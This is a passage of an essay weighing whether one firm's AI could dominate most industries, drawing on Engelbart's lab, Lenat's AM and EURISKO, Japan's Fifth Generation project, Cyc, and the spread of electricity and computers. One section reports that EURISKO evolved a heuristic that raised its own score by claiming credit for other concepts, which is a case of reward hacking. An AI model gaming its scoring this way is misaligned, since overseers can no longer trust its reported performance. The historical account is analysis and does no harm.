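Restraint of this kind is easier if rivals slow down too. Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* describes an essay by Amodei as a call to slow down with a caveat about China, and links to a report that China rejected the call.

### A lead built on capital

Hanson's argument is mostly about ideas, which many companies can use at once, but only one user at a time can have the full power of a particular chip. Yudkowsky added this distinction as a separate factor in his comments on Hanson's list. A good design can spread to many competitors unless patents prevent it, whereas an AI that seized poorly defended computers across the internet could keep other AIs out of them. A company could gain the same kind of exclusive control lawfully by buying the chips.

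The distinction matters more once AI can do most jobs. If every company had equally good AI workers, each company's share of the work would depend mainly on how many it could run. A company with most of the world's AI chips could then supply most of the AI labour, even if its models were no better than free ones.

A company could reach that position without better technology. In the earlier example of machines that build machines, reinvesting half of the output made the stock grow by 20% a year. Suppose one owner starts with 10% of all the machines and reinvests half of its output, while everyone else reinvests 40%, so that their stock grows by 14% a year. That owner would have half of all the machines after about 37 years and 90% after about 73. If it reinvested everything, it would have half after about six years.

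Nothing in this example improves itself, so one owner's AI could in principle come to do most of the work in most industries without recursive self-improvement. But the example assumes that machines can already do all the work and that the other owners do not respond. Those owners would have good reason to reinvest more as their share fell, and governments could break up the leading company. The six-year case is especially doubtful, because the owner would have to take no income from an enormous business.

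Outside investors could speed up the process by financing the leader, but they do not always do so. Yudkowsky pointed out that once Warren Buffett's record was long enough to rule out luck, investors could in principle have put hundreds of billions of dollars into his company, Berkshire Hathaway. Instead, it grew mostly by reinvesting its own gains. Investors can also finance rivals, and many prefer to spread their money.

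The 2026 rankings suggest that money alone does not guarantee the best model. Google had plenty of money when its best model ranked tenth. Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, 175 days behind the proprietary leaders and about three months behind Moonshot. Capital probably affects how much AI a company can run more than how good that AI is.

In "Total Tech Wars" (29 November 2008), Hanson himself considered a group that gained a sudden lead by finding the last key step in brain emulation. If computers were still expensive, emulations would replace workers gradually as computing costs fell. If computing already cost far less than human wages, the group could gain "enormous wealth".

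A company's gain from a secret advance would depend on how many chips it had and how long it kept the secret. Trammell and Korinek estimate that a company with a fifth of Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could have run about 2 million virtual researchers if its software had been as good as the human brain. That is less than a thousandth of the human workforce. If each researcher earned $50,000 a year, together they would have brought in about $25 billion during a 93-day lead.

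## Attempts to build tools that improve themselves: Engelbart and EURISKO

Long before the 2008 debate, two researchers in California tried to build tools that would help produce better tools. Douglas Engelbart ran a laboratory whose staff used their own software to write its replacement. Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program that altered its own rules of thumb. Both projects show how such self-improvement loops behaved in practice, though neither fully tested the UberTool plan, because both men published their methods.

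### Engelbart's plan

Engelbart joined the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1957, and by 1959 he had enough standing to pursue his own research, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute. Programmers at the time seldom worked directly at a computer. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) proposed giving people minute-by-minute help from a computer with a screen. Engelbart wanted to redesign people's equipment, language and symbols, methods, and training together. In his example, an architect draws a building on the screen and learns from the computer that one window will reflect the sun onto the road on midsummer mornings.

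Engelbart recommended starting with a group of four to six people who would build tools for computer programming and immediately use each one to build the next. Since their research consisted largely of programming, each better tool would help them develop further tools. He called this the "regenerative" feature of the plan, and later called the strategy bootstrapping. He expected any one improvement to set off a chain of others, and thought the gains in thinking might eventually compare with the gains in travel since the days of horses and sailing boats.

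Programming also made progress easy to judge, because an observer can check whether a program works and time how long people take to write one to a given specification or to find the faults in someone else's. Engelbart had once wanted controlled experiments with trained subjects and careful records. By 1962 he preferred to build quickly and roughly, because tools that were ready sooner would speed up the rest of the research. He argued that if the group was making progress, nobody would need sophisticated measurements to notice, and that if no gains were obvious after a year or so, the group should become more scientific.

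This was a sensible way to run a small laboratory, but it left little evidence of how strong the loop was.

### The laboratory

For several years, Engelbart's group had too little access to its tools to use them much for building better ones. In *Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques*, a report for NASA, Engelbart (1969) described how 12 people shared one display system in early 1967. It was available for about 20 hours a week, or 100 minutes per person. Extra money from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then paid for a computer that could serve 12 work stations at once.

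On 9 December 1968, Engelbart demonstrated the new system at a computer conference in San Francisco. From the stage he edited text with a mouse, followed links between documents and shared a screen with colleagues at the laboratory in Menlo Park. The computer scientist Andy van Dam still called it "mind boggling" 40 years later, in a remark reprinted in the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*. By April 1970 the laboratory had about 28 researchers and several contracts, one worth $1,515,222 over two years (Engelbart, 1970, *Computer-Augmented Management-System Research and Development of Augmentation Facility*).

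Parts of the loop worked. In 1966 the programmers finished COPE, a system for writing and correcting programs at a screen, and then used it to correct and extend COPE itself. They also wrote special programming languages that let them change the system's commands very quickly.

But when Engelbart's team began writing software for the new computer in 1967, they used the editor and other programming tools that came with it. Engelbart considered the laboratory's own editor superior, but it ran on the old computer, and moving files between the two machines was too inconvenient and costly. So the team used somebody else's tools to build the next generation of its own system, which is where the loop should have helped most.

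The laboratory also bought its computers. It chose a disc drive partly to stay compatible with software that a group at Berkeley was developing. All this fits Yudkowsky's premise that a small group gets most of its technological progress from other people.

During the 1970s ARPA and NASA reduced their support for the laboratory, and several of its researchers moved to PARC, Xerox's new research centre nearby. One was William English, who had built the first mouse with Engelbart and still worked for him in 1970. *Knowledge Workshop Architects' Meeting, 18-21 February, 1975* (Leavitt, 1975) lists him as a guest from Xerox. By then the laboratory was selling subscriptions to its system, as *Knowledge Workshop Development* (1976) describes. In 1978 SRI transferred the commercial rights to the system to Tymshare, a company that sold computer time.

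### Whether the tools made the team faster

The evidence from inside the laboratory is mostly testimony. After an eight-hour session at the screen, Engelbart wrote that he was composing faster and more freely. He felt that the practice would "increase the growth rate of my intellectual capability". He also thought the staff would need to use the editor for hundreds of hours before they could gauge how much it might change their work.

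In 1970, Engelbart reported that a user had adapted an old description of the system for a new report in about half an hour. This figure is hard to interpret without a time for the same job on a typewriter. Duane Stone, who evaluated the project for the Air Force, attributed at least part of the system's success to the staff's "dedication and zeal".

Bair (1974), in *Evaluation and Analysis of an Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, made the first proper study of the system's users. He noted that the previous ten years had been spent developing the system rather than studying its effects. He followed users at an Air Force research centre in New York State for seven months. At the end, 47% said the system had made them more efficient, and more than half said they finished paperwork sooner. A majority thought it had improved their thinking about written work, while 18% disagreed. But three-quarters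 were neutral on whether the quality of their work had risen.

These results are weak evidence. Only 14 people had used the system regularly enough for one of Bair's main comparisons, their answers were not anonymous, and their employer was helping to pay for the system. Bair also appears on the laboratory's staff list for 1972 to 1974. Most of his subjects began by treating the system as an automatic typewriter, and he judged that only about a quarter had reached full "augmentation" by the end. Most importantly, the loop depended on expert programmers improving their own software, which Bair did not measure. Although most of his subjects did research and development in information science, they were learning software that other people had written.

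A strong loop should have been visible even without good measurements. If each year's tools had made the staff 20% faster at building the next year's, they would have worked more than seven times as fast after 11 years. At 2% a year they would have been only 24% faster, a gain too small to distinguish from the effects of a better computer or a few talented recruits. The Doug Engelbart Institute credits bootstrapping with "unprecedented results", and the laboratory did invent a great deal, but 28 gifted people with generous funding might have done so anyway.

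### Rival explanations

Hanson thought that Engelbart's tools lacked thousands of small insights. On this view, even a better-funded laboratory would have fallen short, because no single group could have found so many improvements.

Yudkowsky thought instead that the tools sped up typing and editing but did not affect the thinking. The 2% gain in his word-processor example was an illustration, not a measurement, and he admitted that he was inferring a lot from a single paper. He still identified the central disagreement, because Engelbart had assumed that a person's effectiveness was unlikely to be "intelligence limited", so better tools and methods could raise it a lot.

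Other readers of the 2008 posts denied that Engelbart had failed. One pointed to the internet and Google, and doubted that engineers could place two billion transistors on a chip without using the previous generation of chips. Another was not surprised that most of the innovation came from other people, since Engelbart was only one of many computer scientists. Yudkowsky partly agreed, writing that computer mice did take over the world, but as part of a broad, slow process that blended into ordinary economic growth.

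| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Small insights were missing | Programmers invent much faster with software that decades of use have refined than with the laboratory's software | The refined software helps them hardly more than the original did |
| The tools left the thinking untouched | The tools cut the time people spend typing and editing, but not the time they need to find a good design | People with the tools also find good designs much sooner |
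| The ideas won through other people's products | Later products descend from the laboratory's work, and computing would have advanced more slowly without it | Other groups reached the same ideas independently at about the same time |

Researchers could still run the comparison in the first two rows. They would give three groups of programmers the same design problems, one group using a reconstruction of Engelbart's system, one using modern software, and one using paper and a basic text editor. They would have to time the search for a design separately from the typing.

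Bair's results slightly favour Yudkowsky's explanation, because his subjects produced documents faster but did not judge them to be better. The subjects also believed they were thinking better, which counts against it. English's move to Xerox is weak evidence for the third explanation. That explanation is compatible with either of the others, because it concerns how computing in general spread, whereas Hanson and Yudkowsky were explaining why one laboratory did not pull ahead.

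Engelbart never attempted dominance, so none of the three explains a failed attempt at it. He showed the system to a conference hall full of potential competitors, and the government did not restrict who could read his 1970 report. If he had kept everything private, the laboratory would have had to earn its own money, and it isn't clear what it could have sold.

### How EURISKO changed its own rules

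Lenat tried to automate more of the improvement loop. His first attempt was AM, the Automated Mathematician, which he wrote for his doctorate at Stanford. According to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections, and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to make a more general version of any concept that had few examples. By combining and altering its concepts in this way, AM arrived at the natural numbers, then multiplication, and eventually prime numbers.

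After about 200 discoveries, the share of AM's new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. It spent its time on such things as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, traced the problem to the heuristics, which Lenat had written for set theory. AM could not produce powerful new ones for the other fields it had reached.

Douglas Lenat built EURISKO because his earlier program, AM, had run out of new discoveries. EURISKO stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so it could test them, alter them and apply them to one another. For example, it could use a rule about when to generalise concepts to generalise other rules. If better rules led to still better rules, the program would not stall as AM had.

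The first results were bad. AM had altered small pieces of code in Lisp, a programming language with deep connections to mathematics, and a small change to the code for one mathematical concept often produced another sensible concept. In his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, Lenat reported that the same kinds of change to a heuristic almost always produced a rule that was useless or worse. He therefore designed a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, such as its conditions, actions and estimated worth. A random change to one part now usually produced a rule that at least made sense. The new language, which came from Lenat rather than the self-improvement loop, may have been the most important improvement in the project's history.

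### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Players in the game's national tournament each designed a fleet with an imaginary budget of a trillion credits. Each ship required about 50 decisions about things like armour, fuel and weapons, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships, so no computer could test every possible design.

Johnson reports that Lenat gave the program 146 concepts from the game and left it running at night. It designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and used the results to adjust the designs and the scores of its concepts. The energy gun, for example, started with a score of 500 out of 1,000, which fell to 100 after enough battles in which cheap armour stopped it.

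After some 10,000 simulated battles, EURISKO had a fleet of 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most players brought about 20 agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. In the first battle of the 1981 tournament, EURISKO lost 50 ships, but its opponent lost 19 out of 20. Most of the other opponents surrendered within minutes, and Lenat won the championship in a game he had never played before.

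The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and published the final version only about a week before the event. Lenat said that a week would not have been long enough for the program to find a winning fleet the first time. It was long enough in 1982 because some of the heuristics from 1981 were general enough to work under the new rules. He won again. The organisers told him they would end the tournament if he entered and won a third time, so he withdrew.

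The second win is the best evidence that EURISKO had become better at improving fleets, as well as producing one good fleet. But Lenat helped. Each morning he read the night's results, encouraged the most promising ideas and removed mistakes that would have wasted a lot of the program's time. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. Some later readers suspect that even 40% is too high, since he had a program to promote. Nobody else checked the division of labour at the time, and the tournament results can't settle it because they reflect only the combined performance of Lenat and EURISKO.

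### Why the improvement stalled

Some of the mistakes that Lenat removed came from the scoring system. On one run he noticed that the worth of a new heuristic kept rising. All the heuristic did was find the most highly rated concepts and enter its own name as their creator. Other new heuristics did little except trigger themselves in an endless loop. A program that chooses its own rules by score needs some protection against rules that raise the score without doing any work, and Lenat provided much of it for EURISKO.

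EURISKO never managed to improve its main procedure, which chose a topic, then a task, then a heuristic to apply, and reviewed the results. Lenat had stored this procedure in a form that the program could edit, hoping that it would make improvements. He wrote that such editing "has always resulted in bugs", which he blamed on the program's poor grasp of programming and of learning. Johnson reports that EURISKO could make some parts of its Lisp code more efficient. That is closer to Yudkowsky's optimising compiler than to a program that gets better at discovery.

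The program could also exhaust a subject. On one run, its list of things to try in Traveller shrank for days until EURISKO merged what was left into its general list for games. To continue, it would have needed new concepts or a new field, and a person had to supply the starting concepts for each field.

EURISKO's method suited few fields. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, an earlier paper from the same research, Lenat pointed out that a program learns in this way only if it can see the results of its own experiments. It can do this in mathematics, programming and games because everything happens inside the computer. A program might propose good experiments in molecular biology, but the technology of the time could not carry them out automatically. Most industries are more like biology in this respect, so even a much stronger version of EURISKO would have had trouble learning them without people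 to do the work and report the results. Lenat decided that such programs needed far more knowledge of the everyday world, and he went on to start the Cyc project.

Neither man came close to building a loop that sustained itself or to dominating an industry. Yudkowsky would have predicted this, since he thought gains from a weak loop die out. But the result is also consistent with self-improvement being unnecessary, because the failure of weak loops doesn't show that a strong loop is the only way to dominate an industry. The two cases are better evidence that strong loops were hard to build with the technology of the 1960s to the 1980s.

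EURISKO's two championships are the closest either project came to dominance, and they did not require unlimited improvement. A fleet only had to be better than the others at the tournament, even if the program that designed it would soon have nothing left to try. Winning a tournament is much easier than taking over an industry, though, because an entrant needs no factories, licences or customers, and the other players have only a weekend to respond.

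## Attempts at a general tool without self-improvement: the Fifth Generation project and Cyc

Engelbart and Lenat both expected much of their progress to come from a feedback loop. The reader who objected to Yudkowsky in 2008 cited Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which relied on one much less. The Japanese government launched the project in 1982 and closed it in 1993. Lenat's next project, Cyc, began in 1984 without a feedback loop. He planned for his staff to type in common-sense knowledge until the program knew enough to learn by reading.

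### The Japanese plan

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had helped Japanese firms dominate the market for memory chips. According to *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009), the ministry hoped to take over the computer industry next and show that Japan could do more than copy American technology. In 1979 the Japan Information Processing Development Centre (JIPDEC), an industry body, set up a committee to decide what kind of computer the 1990s would need.

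The committee's findings appeared as JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981). Automation had made Japanese factories very productive, but farming, fishing, distribution, office work and public services had hardly improved. Moto-oka (1983), in *Japan*, cited the price of dinner in a good Tokyo restaurant as one result. The committee, which he chaired, expected the new computers to be "central tools in all areas of social activity". It thought they might make farming and fishing productive enough for Japan to feed itself, and it expected intelligent robots to work in transport and nursing.

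The committee also set numerical targets.

| Task | Target |
|---|---|
| Translating documents | A vocabulary of 100,000 words, with 90% accuracy, people correcting the rest, and a total cost no more than 30% of a human translator's |
| Answering questions in professional fields | At least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules |
| Taking dictation | 10,000 words |
| Playing Go | Roughly the first amateur grade |
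| Reasoning | 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second |

The last target reflects the technical plan to base everything on logic programming. In a logic language, the programmer writes down facts and rules instead of the step-by-step instructions used in most programming languages, and the computer works out what follows. If Aiko is Ben's parent, Ben is Chie's parent, and a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can deduce that Aiko is Chie's grandparent. Each simple deduction counts as one inference. Computers in 1981 could make between 10,000 and 100,000 inferences a second, and the committee wanted about a thousand processors to make them in parallel.

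### What the project built

MITI and private companies set up a research institute called ICOT to run the project. It opened with about 40 researchers and had about 200 by 1992, according to Michard (1992). Koichi Furukawa, who had helped plan the project, reported that MITI paid about 54 billion yen over 11 years, in an account reprinted in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993). *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts that amount to $417 million.

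The researchers began with Prolog, the best-known logic language. Prolog tries one rule after another and goes back to try an alternative when a rule fails. This search is hard to divide among many processors, so the project changed languages, as *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) explains. In the new kind of language, each rule starts with a condition called a guard, and the computer commits to the first rule whose guard succeeds. This removes the need to keep track of alternatives, but it also removes some of Prolog's ability to search for an answer automatically.

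ICOT wrote almost all of its later software, including an operating system of about 133,000 lines, in a language of this kind. It built five parallel machines to run the software and reached 100 million inferences a second, the lower end of its speed target. In *A Report on My Visit to FGCS'92*, Overbeek called the machines and their software a major achievement.

The wider aims had faded by then. Furukawa's list of applications includes computer-aided design, theorem proving, genetics and legal reasoning, but these were demonstrations of parallel computing. Bibel (1992) wrote in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* that the project had met its core targets and dropped some less central ones. He judged it an outstanding scientific success, but thought its economic impact was "probably close to zero".

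Most of the foreign researchers who evaluated the project in 1992 were sympathetic to it. Bibel admitted that he might be biased, since he had shared the project's faith in logic from the start. Shapiro (1992) compared the evaluation workshop to psychological warfare, in which a "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and urge two MITI officials to keep ICOT open. He largely agreed with them, but he had hoped that commercial applications would be well under way by then, and they weren't. He thought ICOT had shown that its approach was practical but not that it was better than the alternatives. Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, conceded that ICOT had not solved "the AI problem" but added that nobody else had either. Since even sympathetic evaluators found no commercial effect, the project probably didn't have much of one.

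### Whether it was a credible attempt to dominate industries

The reader's first claim was that the Fifth Generation project had been a credible attempt at an UberTool. Many informed people did take it seriously. In *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, Gaines described the announcement as a shock to the West and wrote that Japan's record in cars and semiconductors made its plans believable.

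In the best-known warning, the 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan meant to dominate the computer industry and to sell knowledge as a product, like food or oil. They wanted the United States to respond with its own national effort.

Governments and companies outside Japan responded to the Fifth Generation project. The American defence department spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, more than twice what MITI spent. American companies formed a joint research organisation, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Britain ran the Alvey Programme from 1984 to 1990, the European Community started ESPRIT, and Sweden founded a computer science institute. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the project's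 main effect outside Japan was to change how governments organised research. Before the project, European companies and universities had little contact with each other, even within a single country.

The official report supports part of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's reading. It proposed to cultivate information as a resource comparable to food and energy, and it predicted that leadership in computing would give Japan bargaining power. But it also promised technology for the rest of the world. MITI kept that promise by inviting foreign institutes to take part and eventually giving away the software, which a company following Hanson's plan would have kept to itself.

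The project was therefore credible as a bid to lead one industry, computing, but much less so as a bid to dominate most industries. A ministry that supplies better computers to farms, hospitals and offices does not take over their work, and the committee mostly expected existing Japanese firms to become more productive. Gaines suggested an even more modest commercial reason for the project, which was that chipmakers were heading for a surplus only consumers could absorb and so needed computers anyone could use.

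The project's budget was also too small for its larger ambition. MITI spent an average of less than $40 million a year, which could pay for a research institute but not for robots in every industry. Bibel wrote that the early report had included its broad vision for political reasons, and that the public had mistaken this vision for the project's final targets. His account is only partly fair to the public, because the committee had set some precise targets, such as one for the cost of translation.

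### How much it relied on self-improvement

The reader's second claim, that the project made little use of self-improvement, is a good description of what happened, but the plan included more of a self-improvement loop than the reader acknowledged.

JIPDEC wanted computers that could write and modify their own programs and learn from the problems they solved. One planned system would take a description of what a program should do, assemble the program from existing parts, and check that it worked. Another would help engineers design chips, using knowledge from earlier designs. The committee blamed slow progress in AI mostly on computers that were too weak. It also wanted a machine for AI research early in the project, so that researchers could use it for the rest of their work. This is close to Engelbart's strategy of building tools for the people who build tools.

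Part of the loop worked. ICOT built its own workstation for logic programming, wrote its operating system in a logic language, and used the workstation for further research. It also found a shortcut for making new programming languages. A researcher would write an interpreter, which runs programs in the new language one step at a time, and ICOT's software would convert it into a faster compiler. Furukawa considered this one of the project's three most notable early achievements.

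But the machines don't seem to have improved faster as a result. By Furukawa's account, the speed of a single processor in ICOT's machines quadrupled every three years, and so did the number of components on a chip across the industry. If ICOT's tools had given its engineers a large advantage, its processors should have improved faster than the chips inside them. The parallel design added further speed, but people had devised it. The project's experience fits Yudkowsky's premise that most of the progress an organisation uses comes from outside.

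### Whether it needed human-level AI

Whether the third claim, that the project did not rely on human-level AI, is right depends on which part of the plan one considers. JIPDEC expected the computers' intelligence to "approach that of a human being", and Gaines quotes a 1982 version by Moto-oka in which it would "match" a human's. The committee also wanted the computers to have abilities to learn and make inferences "just like ours".

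The numerical targets were much lower. The translation system would leave a tenth of the work to human editors, and the Go program would lose to any strong player. The committee wanted computers to make routine logical judgements and to give people information for the important ones. None of this required a machine that could do everything a skilled person can.

Meeting these targets could have been enough to take over some industries. A firm that translated documents at 30% of its rivals' cost could have driven most of them out of business. But the trades that depend on translation, dictation and answering technical questions make up only a small part of the economy. To dominate most industries, the owner would also have needed the robots that the committee imagined in farming, transport and nursing, which it expected to have senses and intelligence approaching a person's.

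So the reader was right about the targets, but meeting them would not have produced an UberTool. The parts of the plan that might have produced one came much closer to requiring human-level AI. A collection of lesser tools would have faced the problem of bottleneck tasks.

### Cyc

Lenat started Cyc at MCC, the research organisation that American companies had formed in response to the Fifth Generation project. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) identified two problems with the expert systems of the time, which were programs that applied a specialist's rules. The first was that they were brittle, meaning they failed on problems their builders had not foreseen. A medical program might diagnose a rusty car with measles, for example, because nobody had told it that cars don't catch diseases. The second was that people had to enter all the knowledge the programs used, which was very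 expensive.

Cyc was supposed to solve both problems by providing common-sense knowledge that any later program could build on. People would write the first statements by hand in a logical language. Once Cyc had enough statements to interpret ordinary text, it would read, ask questions about passages it couldn't interpret, and store what it learned.

Even simple statements turned out to need qualifications. For example, Cyc included the statement that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Lenat (1995) pointed out that statements like this can be wrong in situations such as heart surgery. His team therefore had to record the context in which each statement held, which meant identifying assumptions people seldom notice they make.

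In the same article, Lenat wrote that Cyc was approaching the transition to learning from language, and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. Cyc never made that transition on the scale he had planned. In 1986 he had estimated that it would need about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 2017 it had roughly 24.5 million statements, though the size depends on what one counts, and a column in Cognitive World put it at only 15 million items. Its staff had by then put in well over 1,000 person-years. The total cost over four decades was probably about $200 million.

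These figures allow a rough check on whether Cyc's growing knowledge made it easier to add more. By 1995, about 100 person-years of work had produced around a million hand-written statements, or 10,000 per person-year. From then until 2017, the rate was at most about 26,000 per person-year, and some of that increase came from importing existing data. If Cyc's knowledge had sped up its own growth enough to replace the staff, the rate would have risen much more.

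After Cyc left MCC in the mid-1990s, Lenat's company, Cycorp, sold it for tasks such as merging lists of drug names and searching medical records. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) advertised human reasoning "at enterprise scale", but these uses were specialised, and each required extra work on the customer's own subject. They kept the company in business for decades, which few AI firms of the 1980s managed, without making Cyc the common foundation Lenat had wanted.

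Hanson defended Cyc during the 2008 debate, in a post called "I Heart Cyc". He thought that anyone who admired EURISKO should take seriously the lesson Lenat had drawn from it, that knowledge matters more than a program's design. Critics had objected to Cyc's logical language and its secrecy, among other things, but Hanson replied that any project of this size would attract such complaints. He expected that developers with a better design would still want to import Cyc's knowledge, since no other collection was nearly as large and well integrated.

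Yudkowsky answered that Cyc contained hardly any knowledge. He suggested replacing all the English words in an AI's database with meaningless symbols to see what it could still do. A chess program would play just as well. Cyc could still do some simple logic and counting, but in his view nothing would connect its symbols to the real world. This was too harsh a description of a product that some customers paid for, but later developments have favoured him over Hanson on the main point, since language models acquired a great deal of common sense from ordinary text without their developers needing to import Cyc.

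The planned reading stage would have been a form of recursive self-improvement, since everything Cyc learned would have helped it understand the next text. It would have been more limited than the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, because Cyc would have added to its knowledge while programmers remained responsible for its reasoning software. The multiplier k still applies. If every 100 statements had enabled Cyc to learn another 90 by itself, it could have ended up with ten times as many statements as its staff entered, but they would have had to keep entering more. If every 100 had led to another 110, Cyc could have continued without them until it ran out of useful things to read.

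Cyc is therefore a poor example of a general tool without self-improvement. It lacked self-improvement for 40 years only because the stage meant to provide it never properly began.

### Why the projects failed

Cheaper general-purpose hardware explains much of the Fifth Generation project's commercial failure. Bibel noted that by the time engineers finish a specialised machine, ordinary computers may have improved enough to cancel its advantage. At the rate of progress Furukawa reported, an ordinary computer would take about five years to match a specialised one that was ten times as fast. ICOT could redesign its machines, but its competitors spread the cost of each new chip over millions of sales. *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) attributes the failure to Japanese companies' refusal to turn ICOT's hardware into products.

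The special hardware also isolated the researchers. Most of ICOT's software ran only on its own machines, so few outsiders could try it. *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* argues that this deprived the project of early feedback, and that lending machines to other laboratories did not help much. Shapiro thought people who needed an application should have developed it themselves, where they would use it. MITI paid for a two-year follow-on project to adapt the software to ordinary computers, but it began only in 1993. Although the project was open by policy, its incompatible machines cut it off from the small improvements of a large community. Hanson expected secrecy to isolate UberTool in the same way.

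Faster hardware would not have been enough, though, because the technical approach was also wrong for many of the original aims. AI systems now meet the committee's targets for translation, dictation, answering questions and Go, mainly by learning from examples instead of reasoning from hand-written rules. *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), a profile of Lenat from the week after AlphaGo's neural networks beat one of the world's best Go players, quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who had called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI".

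The lack of a strong feedback loop is the least convincing explanation for the Fifth Generation's missed targets, because other developers later reached them through human research, more data and much faster chips. A stronger loop might only have given ICOT better logic programs sooner. The explanation works better for Cyc, whose plan depended on the program taking over its staff's work. But the effect of the weak loop is hard to separate from the effect of how Cyc represented knowledge, because a different representation might have let the program start reading.

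Only a working UberTool built without self-improvement could be a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim, so the Fifth Generation project isn't one. The well-informed people who took the plan seriously expected too much of it. The governments that spent money in response were also insuring against a Japanese success, which is sensible even when success is unlikely.

The failure doesn't support Yudkowsky much either. If self-improvement is necessary, every attempt without it will fail. If it isn't necessary but the task is extremely hard, perhaps nine attempts in ten will fail anyway. On those numbers, someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the project should raise the probability that self-improvement is necessary from 50% to only about 53%.

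## How long general-purpose technologies take to spread, from electricity to AI

Unlike the Fifth Generation project and Cyc, electricity and computers became general tools used in most industries, and people supplied nearly all the ideas that improved them. Economists call technologies like these general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who made the term standard in the 1990s, described such a technology as one that spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps getting better and cheaper for its users, and makes further inventions easier in the industries that use it. Small electric motors, for example, led to the power drill and the washing machine.

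New inventions of this kind give the motor makers more customers and more reason to improve their motors. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought this loop runs too slowly in a market economy, because the makers and users of a technology are separate firms that can't easily predict each other's inventions. A company that owned both sides could plan them together, which is a point in UberTool's favour.

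A technology can also enter an industry without taking it over. A shirt factory with electric motors still needed people to cut and sew. The history of electricity and computers is therefore better evidence about how fast a general-purpose technology spreads and who profits from it than about whether one could do most of an industry's work.

### Electric power in American factories

The economic historian Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), described how slowly factories adopted electric power. Power stations began selling electricity in New York and London in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of American homes had electric light. Motors did not supply half of factory power until about 1920.

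In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned even when most of the machines were idle, and every machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. When owners first bought electric motors, they mostly used each one to turn a shorter shaft for a group of machines. This saved some energy but changed little else about the factory.

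The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them, on a single floor in a lighter building. But an owner whose old factory still worked had little reason to pull it down.

Suppose, hypothetically, that factories last 40 years, that there are equal numbers of every age, and that every new one has electric motors. One-fortieth of the old factories close each year, so half of the industry becomes electric after 20 years, even if every owner understands the advantages from the start. If the industry also grows by 5% a year, this takes only about nine years. David likewise found that fast-growing industries, such as tobacco, metal goods and electrical machinery, had the most opportunity to build electric factories early.

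Factories in the United States began to electrify rapidly only after 1914–17, when the price of power from regulated utilities fell relative to other prices. In the 1920s, manufacturing productivity, after allowing for extra labour and equipment, grew about 5 percentage points a year faster than in the decade before. David found that growth in motor capacity could account for about half of this acceleration, but the link is statistical, and other changes in the 1920s may have caused some of that half.

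No single company carried out this change. General Electric and Westinghouse made much of the equipment and agreed in 1896 to share patents. Utilities and factories' own generators supplied the current, and thousands of manufacturers installed the motors. If General Electric had kept its motors for itself and tried to enter its customers' trades, it would have had to work out better layouts for each trade without those manufacturers' experience. Hanson's point about dispersed insights implies that this would have been difficult.

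### Computers and the delay in productivity

David was trying to explain a similar delay with computers. Businesses had been buying them since the early 1950s, but American output per hour grew by only about 1.5% a year between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, more slowly than in the decades before. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* explains that a new technology may even seem to hurt productivity at first, because firms pay for equipment and training before their output rises.

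Productivity began to grow faster five years after David's paper. Output per hour rose by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, and economists credit computers with much of the improvement. David's comparison is more convincing because he made it before this happened. But growth slowed again after 2004, even though companies had more computers than ever. In a longer version of the paper, David (1989) had warned that the analogy had many limitations if taken very literally.

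Computers also made many firms rich. IBM dominated the market for large computers, and Intel and Microsoft later profited greatly from personal computers. Companies in banking, aviation and retail bought computers and stayed in business.

Electrical manufacturers used electric motors, and chip designers used computers, so both technologies meet the loosest definition of recursive self-improvement. But people had to work out better ways to use them, such as new factory layouts for electric motors, and those ideas were enough for both technologies to spread to most industries. A general-purpose technology can therefore spread without using intelligence of its own to improve itself. In each case, however, about four decades passed between the first commercial use and a clear rise in productivity.

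### Where the comparison with AI fails

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI already appears to have all three characteristics of a general-purpose technology. They expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity but are very uncertain about how large and how soon. AI can reach users much faster than electricity did because most companies already have computers and internet connections.

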